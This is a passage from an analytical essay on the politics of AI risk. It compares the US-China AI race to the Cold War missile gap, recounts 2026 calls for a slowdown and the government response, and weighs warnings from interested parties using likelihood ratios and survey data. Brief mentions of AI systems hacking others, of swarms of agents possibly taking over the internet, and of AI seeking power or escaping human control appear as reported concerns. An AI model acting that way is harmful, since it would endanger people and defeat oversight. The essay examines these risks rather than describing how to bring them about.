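| December 1957 | 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop went further, predicting that the Soviet Union would have 1,500 missiles by 1963 and the United States 130. John F. Kennedy made the predicted gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt it, because American spy planes had found no sign of a large Soviet deployment, but he could not say so without revealing what the planes had seen.

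The agencies disagreed in ways that matched their interests. The US Air Force, which would operate new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviet Union had only a few. But the mistake could have happened without anyone lying, because the 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build if it tried, and many people took them as a forecast of what it would build.

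In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no missile gap, and satellite photographs confirmed this that year. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons to want them, such as the vulnerability of its bombers, so we can't attribute the whole programme to the false estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

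Many Chinese companies publish AI models that anyone can download and test, whereas nobody outside the Soviet military could inspect its rockets. Outsiders can therefore test a claim that China's released models are a year behind, or a month. Unreleased models and the Chinese government's intentions are still largely hidden, and the argument for racing depends heavily on both.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

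In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, framed its first recommendation as part of a race with China. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. Under the proposal, the government would sign long contracts with AI and data-centre companies and give their supplies the highest military priority.

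The commission described China's investment in chips, computing power and military AI in detail. It offered much less evidence that the Chinese government had a crash programme to build general intelligence, which is what would justify an American one. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Helberg was not a disinterested judge, because he also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts.

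Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, criticised this kind of reasoning in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little public evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first, and that Beijing's plans emphasised using AI throughout the economy. The idea of an all-or-nothing race came mainly from the United States. He warned that this idea could become self-fulfilling, because Chinese leaders who saw America racing for a decisive weapon would have a reason to race too.

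The original Manhattan Project supports his point better than the commission's. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that the German programme was far from producing a bomb, but the American project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned over this, and almost none of his colleagues did the same.

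Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument has a weakness, since we would expect a secret programme to leave little public evidence. Some of the public evidence also counts against the argument. In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose founder openly aims for general intelligence, released a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best on several reasoning tests. The head of Alibaba said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's ambitions don't amount to a state programme, but US policy also relies on private companies.

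### When restraint fails

Defenders of racing can accept that the evidence is thin and still argue that the United States should not hold back alone. The history of biological weapons supports this argument. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States lost little by its restraint because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but a similar deception over superintelligence could matter far more.

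Companies make the same argument about each other. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic used it in February 2026 when dropping its pledge to stop developing models whose risks the company could not control.

A hypothetical example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the United States values an outcome in which both countries hold back at 10 points. Racing alone is worth 8, because an unsafe AI is a danger to its owner too. If both race, the result is worth 4, and if only China races, it is worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that China is racing. The expected values are then:

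Holding back: 10 × (1 − *p*)

Racing: 8 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p*

Holding back is better when *p* is below one third. At 20%, holding back is worth 8 points and racing is worth 7.2, but at 50%, holding back is worth 5 and racing is worth 6. An official who persuades Congress that the chance that China will race is 50% instead of 20% therefore changes the best policy from holding back to racing, though nothing in China has changed. If China's leaders reason in the same way, the American decision will make them race too, and both countries will end up with 4 points instead of the 10 they would have had if both had held back.

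If racing alone is worth 12 points because the winner gains lasting dominance, racing is better whatever China does. The commission's case depends on this assumption at least as much as on its account of China. An agreement could still leave both countries better off, at 10 points each instead of 4, but each would be tempted to cheat, so the agreement would need inspections or some other way to detect a secret programme.

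### The warnings of September 2026

The race argument faced its strongest challenge when people running the American side of the race asked to slow down. The summer's hacking incidents had helped lead to this request. OpenAI had halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and Amodei had signed the employees' July letter.

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. Evan Hubinger backed him. The Straits Times reported Hubinger as adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for ensuring that an AI more capable than people would obey them. Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the same week that no laboratory had solved the problem well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed.

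The company leaders followed on Saturday, when Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development and Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitments. Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet.

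*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted Trump as saying on Sunday that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, though he conceded that "we can put guardrails". On Monday he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference, and told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax". Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, has also called the risks overblown.

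In television interviews on Sunday, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Two days later he said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

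Some campaigners did want an immediate pause, but Amodei's plan was milder and included negotiations with China. Johnson answered the harsher proposal and so avoided saying what was wrong with Amodei's. His argument about China is also weaker against a slowdown that includes China, although he could reasonably doubt that Beijing would agree to one or keep to it.

The administration's allies gave contradictory reasons. David Sacks repeated his charge that Amodei wanted rules that would hobble newer competitors, while Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules could hardly protect the leading companies from competitors and also bankrupt them. Sacks had a better point when he told the companies to slow down if they were frightened and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". OpenAI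 had shown in August that a company could slow down without permission. But a joint slowdown might break competition law, so the companies do need the government's permission for that.

The administration had not always treated the race with China as decisive. In December 2025 Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its most powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Officials argued that this would keep China dependent on American technology. Even so, a few weeks of extra safety tests seem no more likely to make the United States lose the race than these chip sales.

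Other politicians wanted to do more. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that on the night of the executives' appeal he had spoken to Klobuchar about legislation on the gravest threats. He thought guardrails were possible without harming America's lead, AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the pre-election recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

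While the argument about extinction went on, an AI bill with almost no opposition was advancing. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reported that House leaders had scheduled a vote that week on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which had left its committee by 52 votes to 0. The bill would require state regulators to consider making large data centres pay the full cost of any new power lines or substations they need, though regulators could decide against it.

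### From refusal to a voluntary promise

On the morning of 29 September, Johnson told CNBC that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, as Stan (2026) reported in *'I hope it's voluntary'*. Trump hosted the executives for lunch that day and afterwards signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to use independent auditors, strengthen their internal controls and work to stop their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways". According to the text, it might "over time" make sense to turn these steps into law.

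Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that when Trump was asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." It also reported that Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate that day to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and would have had 72 hours to report any incident that threatened national security. Cruz objected, and a single objection was enough to stop the bill.

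Cruz said he shared the concern about safety and was working with Thune and Klobuchar on a different bill. He thought Warner's bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. The Take It Down Act had also given websites a new legal duty, but it did not apply to the development of advanced models.

The lunch fits O'Shaughnessy's third prediction closely. The guests named in news reports were executives, cabinet members and the Speaker, and none were from unions or civil rights groups. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that one guest, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. At the lunch, Trump also repeated his support for building data centres quickly, despite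 local opposition.

That day he told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change the campaigners had not asked for. Johnson's office soon described the guests as "super intelligence industry leaders". If officials use the word for every chatbot, campaigners for limits on superintelligence will find it harder to explain what those limits would cover.

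### The talks with Xi

Trump also met China's president, Xi Jinping, in late September. Experts had told Fortune that a slowdown agreement was unlikely (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*), and the two leaders did not agree to one. But the American side announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026).

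The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

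According to Bessent, the understanding went further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it is unwritten, which makes it hard to enforce, and neither country accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI. Still, two months after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump was discussing guardrails with China, which he had given as the reason not to slow down. The meetings are evidence against the idea that rivalry makes any agreement impossible.

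### How far the warnings moved governments

| | What leaders discussed | Where money went | What governments enacted or agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023–24 | Misuse and loss of control of advanced AI | £100 million for the safety institute, £10 million for regulators | Online Safety Act, already years in preparation |
| Paris summit and United States, 2025 | Investment and opportunity | €109 billion of mostly private investment in France | Take It Down Act |
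| United States, autumn 2026 | Extinction, slowing down and China | Continued support for data-centre expansion | A voluntary pledge and talks with China |

O'Shaughnessy was right that governments would leave the people AI already affects out of important discussions. His fear that governments would be diverted from present harms fits British spending in 2023 better than legislation, since the British and American laws in the table both address such harms. Governments did adopt costly policies, but mostly to win the race with China. Fear of superintelligence had not produced the licensing system he warned about, and an administration that called such fears a hoax still backed rapid construction of data centres.

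We can't isolate the effect of the September warnings, because they came during a series of hacking incidents and an election campaign. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken between Trump's "hoax" remark and the lunch, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It seems unlikely that Trump would have gathered the executives and signed a safety pledge that month if nobody had raised the alarm. The warnings probably changed what he felt he had to do publicly, but the companies were left with no new legal duties.

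The same administration had acted much faster over a specific fault. In June, it imposed export controls that kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Officials could point to a particular product and already had a legal power to use, but they had neither when it came to Amodei's forecast for the next six to 12 months.

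Congress has a similar habit of waiting. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner told AP. Congress acted quickly in the financial crisis of 2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic, but only after the damage had begun. In 2024, a group of senators from both parties recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion on developing AI and making it safe, but little followed.

The November elections may have changed government priorities more than the warnings did. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) said that members of the new Congress wanted to regulate AI heavily, but that their bills would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Take It Down Act had that much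 support, but a single senator was able to block Warner's bill.

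## How to judge a claim made by an interested party

Almost everyone who talks about superintelligence has something to gain from being believed. A reader who ignored them all would have few sources left and would commit the genetic fallacy, rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Examples include "Amodei sells AI, so his warnings are false" and "Andreessen invests in AI, so the danger he dismisses must be real."

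A speaker's motive affects how much we learn from what they say. If a car dealer tells a buyer that the brakes are fine, they may well be fine, but the dealer would have said so even if they weren't. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) sorted people who reacted to September's appeals for a slowdown into three camps: those who believed the executives, those who thought the executives were fooling everyone, and those who didn't know. They proposed a fourth for people who suspect that the executives are fooling us and that AI may kill us all anyway.

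### What a warning is worth

A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how much more probable a statement is if the claim behind it is true than if the claim is false. To update a belief, we multiply the odds we started with by the ratio:

Odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose, for illustration, that we think a new AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and then its maker warns us about it. Suppose also that the company would give this warning 80% of the time if the system were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe, since warnings also bring publicity. Out of 100 such systems, the company would warn us about 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 48 of the 80 safe ones. Only 16 of the 64 warnings would be correct, so our estimate should rise from 20% to 25%.

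Suppose a researcher resigns to give the same warning, at great personal sacrifice. Few people would do that even over a real danger, so we might put the chance at 30% if the danger is real and 5% if it is not. That makes six correct warnings and four mistaken ones, so our belief that the danger is real should rise to 60%. A resignation is much rarer than a company's warning, but it is six times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, whereas the company's warning is only a third more likely.

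Because this company warns readily, we would learn more from its silence than from its warning. It would stay silent about four of the dangerous systems and 32 of the safe ones, so its silence about a system should lower our belief that the system is dangerous to 11%.

Jacob Coxon gave up Anthropic shares when he resigned, so his warning counts as a costly one. Giving up money shows that a person is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. The 5% figure is based on the assumption that researchers rarely talk themselves into believing in an imaginary danger. If the chance of that were 15%, 12 of the 18 warnings would be mistaken, and our belief should rise only to 33%.

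Companies can also make sacrifices to act on their warnings. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called the remedies in Dario Amodei's September essay "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing its own development. On that evidence, the essay's warning involved little sacrifice. Anthropic later postponed training its next model by about two months, and this delay deserves more weight because its rivals could carry on. Still, for a company of that size, a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping would be.

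### Witnesses who know one another

If a second researcher resigned with the same warning, we could multiply the odds by six again only if the two resignations were independent, meaning that once we know whether the danger is real, knowing one researcher's decision doesn't help us predict the other's. In that case, our belief would rise from 60% to 90%, and a third independent resignation would take it to 98%.

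Friends and colleagues rarely decide independently. Suppose one researcher has already resigned over a danger. A close colleague who has heard the same arguments might have a 50% chance of following if the danger is imaginary and a 60% chance if it is real. The second resignation is therefore only 1.2 times as likely when the danger is real, and it should raise our belief that it is real from 60% to 64% instead of 90%.

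Karpf's main objection in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), written two days after Coxon's announcement, is that the insiders' agreement is weaker evidence than their numbers suggest. He had no doubt that they believed what they were saying, but he pointed out that nearly the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up around online writing about reasoning and AI. People who learned the subject from the same teachers, socialise together and depend on the same few funders can all repeat one person's mistake.

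Paul Christiano's case shows how hard it is to count independent witnesses. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and started a non-profit, but he is not a fully independent check on Amodei. In a 2017 interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei described OpenAI's safety team as consisting so far of himself and Christiano. Each may have good reasons for his view, but they worked out some of those reasons together.

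Sceptics' opinions aren't always independent either. If ten partners at one venture capital firm all think the danger is exaggerated, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to ten separate ones. When many people rely on the same argument, we usually learn more by checking the argument than by counting the people it has persuaded.

### The case against a corporate plot

In October 2026 Alexander called the theories about companies' hidden motives "clearly false", whether the supposed motive was advertising, distracting the public or regulatory capture. He argued that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot like this would be "incredibly dumb".

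His main evidence about unaffiliated experts is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts of people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals in 2024. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

The wording covers more than extinction, since people could survive and still permanently lose control of their future. AI Impacts concedes in its methods *FAQ* that many respondents may have had such outcomes in mind, and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can be misleading. The group randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of the question: one about future AI advances in general, one about people's inability to control AI, and one about the next 100 years. In 2023 the median answer to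 each version was either 5% or 10%.

The response rate is low. AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, which used nearly the same method, and 15% replied. If half of those who replied put the risk at 5% or more, we can be sure only that about 7% of everyone invited held that view. Those who didn't reply might have been far less worried.

AI Impacts has good reasons to think its respondents were not unusually worried about AI to begin with. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention danger, and 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10% said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. Most importantly, people who had thought about the subject little or not at all gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else.

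So committed campaigners did not produce the 5% figure. But some of the people who did could not remember ever thinking about the question, which makes the figure a poor guide to the size of the risk. The wording of a question also affects the answers a great deal. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that every job would be automated only by 2116, though the two should arrive at about the same time. In another group's study, people gave chances of extinction nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

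Who is surveyed matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question, asked of the audience at a Harvard talk before it began. The average in the 2023 survey of researchers was 16.2%. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are presumably more worried than most, although the talk also took place more than two years after the survey and the question was worded slightly differently.

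The survey doesn't need to be very accurate for Alexander's purpose, because he only needed it to show that people who own no part of an AI company are worried too, and it does. When AI Impacts compared researchers in industry and academia in 2023, both groups gave medians of at least 5%. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed, who came from companies and universities, named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

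Alexander was less careful about individuals when he wrote that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until he began warning the public full-time. His resignation makes his warning more credible, but he is still not an outsider.

#### Warnings older than the companies

In October 2013, in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Alexander says Amodei did not work in technology. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They can't have invented these fears to raise their companies' share prices, because the companies had not been founded.

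Alexander also retells a New Yorker story about OpenAI in 2017. Page Hedley, a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired, proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to prevent a dangerous arms race. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers this correctly, at least one of the people most concerned with OpenAI's business did not think safety would help it.

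These early statements are good evidence of sincerity, but commercial interests may still have influenced later ones. Altman has changed his emphasis more than once. In November 2023, when OpenAI was selling a very successful product, he said he did not think we were all going to go extinct. In September 2026 he joined the call to slow down. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, or he may have said what suited the company at the time, and we can't tell which from a 2015 blog post.

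Investors may also have favored founders who hold this belief. A founder who thinks AI will be powerful enough to end the world also thinks it will be powerful enough to make a fortune, and investors might prefer that founder to a more cautious one. The leaders of successful AI companies would then be unusually worried about AI even if they had all been sincere.

The 2013 debate creates another difficulty for Alexander. It shows that Amodei came to his view before he had a financial interest in it, but also that he was discussing the subject with Yudkowsky, one of the most influential campaigners. The same evidence that counts against a commercial motive therefore makes it harder to treat Amodei and the campaigners as independent witnesses.

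#### Whether a plot would make sense

The claim that a plot would be dumb is the weakest of the three, but it has some merit. If frightening people were an easy way to make money, more of the industry would do it. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The warnings have also led to a bill that would ban much of what the companies sell.

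A warning can benefit one company while hurting the industry as a whole, as long as its competitors share the harm. A company may also have expected its warning to help it and failed to foresee a public backlash. Harm to the industry is therefore better evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy than against one company phrasing a sincere warning to its own advantage.

A statement published on 18 November 2026 gives another reason to doubt a common plot. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want faster AI development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.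 The Center for AI Safety organised the statement and reported in its newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) that it gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The same organisation had collected executives' signatures, including Amodei's, for the 2023 statement on extinction. If its campaign were meant to promote AI companies, it would be unlikely to attack the one best known for its warnings just before that company sold shares to the public. The signers are more varied than a group of former colleagues, so their agreement counts for more. But they agreed about Anthropic's conduct, not about the chance of extinction. A campaigner could sign because they think Anthropic is reckless, and an accelerationist because they find its calls for regulation hypocritical.

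Alexander has defended safety-minded companies that race ahead, and Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticised him for it in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Buterin is a wealthy donor to the safety cause and has admired Alexander since his teens. Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the "good" companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objected that this is the same as openly trying to dominate the world with AI, only in gentler language.

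If Buterin is right, we can't learn much about a company's motives from its decision to race, because a cynical company would race for the money and a sincere one might race to get there before somebody worse. Critics therefore read too much into the racing when they treat it as proof that the warnings are fake, and so do defenders who treat it as a sign of responsibility.

### Sceptics with something to sell

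The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose an executive whose company sells AI chips says there is nothing to fear, and that he would say so 95% of the time if the danger were imaginary and 70% if it were real. If we again start with a 20% belief that the danger is real, then out of 100 systems he would reassure us about 76 of the 80 safe ones and 14 of the 20 dangerous ones, so our belief should fall to about 16%. His reassurance should change our belief very little, about as much as the AI company's warning.

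*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) criticises a wave of social media posts that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston argued that industry insiders and political groups were spreading much of this accusation out of self-interest. He granted that well-funded groups also promote the warnings and deserve scepticism. But few people had looked into the accusers' funding, even though the accusers told everyone to look at who was funding the warnings.

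The sceptics' financial interests don't make their accusation false either, so it is fairer to apply Alexander's tests to them. Some doubters, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, have no stake in the industry. Some interested sceptics also held their views before they had their present interests. Alexander remarks that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. The implication that the company explains his view is unfair, because LeCun co-wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* for Scientific American in 2019, well before he had that company. He worked for Facebook at the time, so he was not disinterested, but if Alexander accepts early statements of alarm as proof of sincerity, he should accept early statements of doubt as well.

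Sceptics have sacrificed less for their views. It is hard to find an executive who lost money by saying that superintelligence was not dangerous, since that opinion usually helps to sell AI. A sceptic's equivalent of Coxon's resignation might be a safety researcher who gave up a well-paid job after deciding that the danger was imaginary, or an AI company that told investors its models would never become superintelligent. Arvind Narayanan's retreat from the distraction argument also deserves some extra weight, because he was conceding a point to the other side.

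We can apply these tests without knowing what anyone privately thinks. Baum's two kinds of sceptic, intellectual and politicised, may say exactly the same thing, but we can still ask whether they would have said it if it were false.

### Forecasts that 2026 could check

Nobody can check a warning of extinction in advance, but we can check whether companies exaggerate what their AI can do, which is part of the charge of hype. If they do, their forecasts of its future abilities should usually be wrong.

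An interested party's forecast can be right about the direction of change but too confident about the date. In March 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had reached that share of the company's own code contributions. This came a year after Amodei's deadline, and at a company that builds the tool and has strong reason to use it.

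Elon Musk made a worse forecast in April 2024, when he said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis still expected artificial general intelligence to take another two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. Hassabis's standard, a system with the full range of human mental abilities, is somewhat different from Musk's, but Musk's forecast does not seem to have come true by any common definition.

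People who expected progress to stall made even worse predictions. In August 2025, Cal Newport suggested in the New Yorker article *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that the gains from larger models were running out. Three months earlier, Chollet and colleagues had reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that one of OpenAI's best models scored 3% on their test of abstract reasoning. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the test, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

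Buterin summed up the change by saying that AI meant chatbots in 2024, and that by 2026 "we are proving the Riemann Hypothesis". That conjecture about prime numbers had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI in November. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

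Many academic researchers had also been too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. These researchers had less reason than the companies to exaggerate, and their forecasts were moving towards the companies' timetable.

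Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 made a more specific forecast. They expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable systems for internal use. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos Preview fits that forecast, although in June the company put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards.

Sceptics were right about reliability. Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models make mistakes no competent person would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered questions. A business that lets an AI agent work unsupervised will care more about the second figure.

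Evidence from 2026 weakened the claim that companies were making up their technology's power, though the dates they predicted were often too early. Most of the sceptics' argument that AI would never be capable enough to be dangerous no longer holds.

Evidence that AI is becoming more capable does little to weaken Thorstad's argument about power-seeking, because he questions what a very capable AI would want, not whether anyone can build one. An AI that wants power is about as likely to prove the Riemann hypothesis as one that doesn't, so a proof would be little evidence either way. A company can also be good at predicting what it will build next year, which is partly under its control, without being good at predicting whether it could stop what it has built. We should give some weight to the companies' forecasts about capability, but that gives us very little reason to trust their forecasts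 about extinction.

### How much evidence a grave risk needs

People who agree on all this evidence can still disagree about how much attention it warrants. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk, so he also has an interest in the conclusion.

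Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be nothing, because missing a real one could be fatal. A criminal court does the reverse and lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case the burden of proof falls on the side whose mistake would do more harm. For AI, Price thinks it falls on people who want to dismiss the danger.

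He also describes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, argued for hours that the weather was too cold for the rockets' seals. NASA officials were appalled, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

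The Challenger example makes listening to warnings look easier than it is. We remember those engineers because they were right, while historians rarely write about launches that went well despite objections. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 would be a much less persuasive example. Price acknowledges that the engineers had helped design the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the kind of AI that people fear most.

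He suggests holding AI to the standard of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept. The limit is hard to apply because he doesn't say what should count as a flight for AI. One chance in 10 million per year would be extremely strict, but one chance in 10 million per chatbot conversation would allow a catastrophe almost every day.

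A common objection to Price's principle, known as Pascal's mugging, is that it would let anyone demand anything by describing a huge enough disaster. Price replies that experts give an AI catastrophe a chance that is far from tiny. That reply relies on estimates like those in the researcher survey, which can change greatly with the wording of the question.

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who warn about AI risk. He points to the Bletchley summit, the Future of Life Institute's fortune and California's SB 1047, and says this "unprecedented level of international concern" needs a correspondingly strong argument. He doesn't think it has one, since he rejects the argument from power-seeking and notes that the other leading argument, based on runaway self-improvement, has also faced challenges. He adds that doubts about AI risk may make it more attractive to spend the money on poverty,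 global health and climate change.

Part of this disagreement disappears once we separate looking into a risk from spending heavily on it. Research and testing take few resources compared with the harm a catastrophe would do, so a low bar makes sense for them. A permanent ban on a technology sacrifices much more and should have to meet a higher bar. Price was mainly arguing that the danger deserved to be taken seriously, and Thorstad was mainly objecting to how far governments and donors had already gone.

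They also disagree about how to interpret the experts' estimates. Refuting the arguments that Thorstad criticises should lower researchers' 5% estimate if they gave it because they accept those arguments, but not if they gave it because they work with the technology and don't trust it. Those who had barely thought about the subject probably didn't base their 5% on the arguments, but that is little reason to trust it more.

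Governments also can't simply ask experts to rank the risks for them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 types of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' concerns, but 20th when they rated severity.

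A hypothetical budget shows how much depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe. Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend on one of three programmes:

- Malaria prevention saves a life for every $5,000, or 200,000 lives in all.
- Better testing of medical AI prevents 20,000 deaths.
- Research on controlling superintelligence removes one hundredth of whatever risk there is that it will kill all eight billion people alive.

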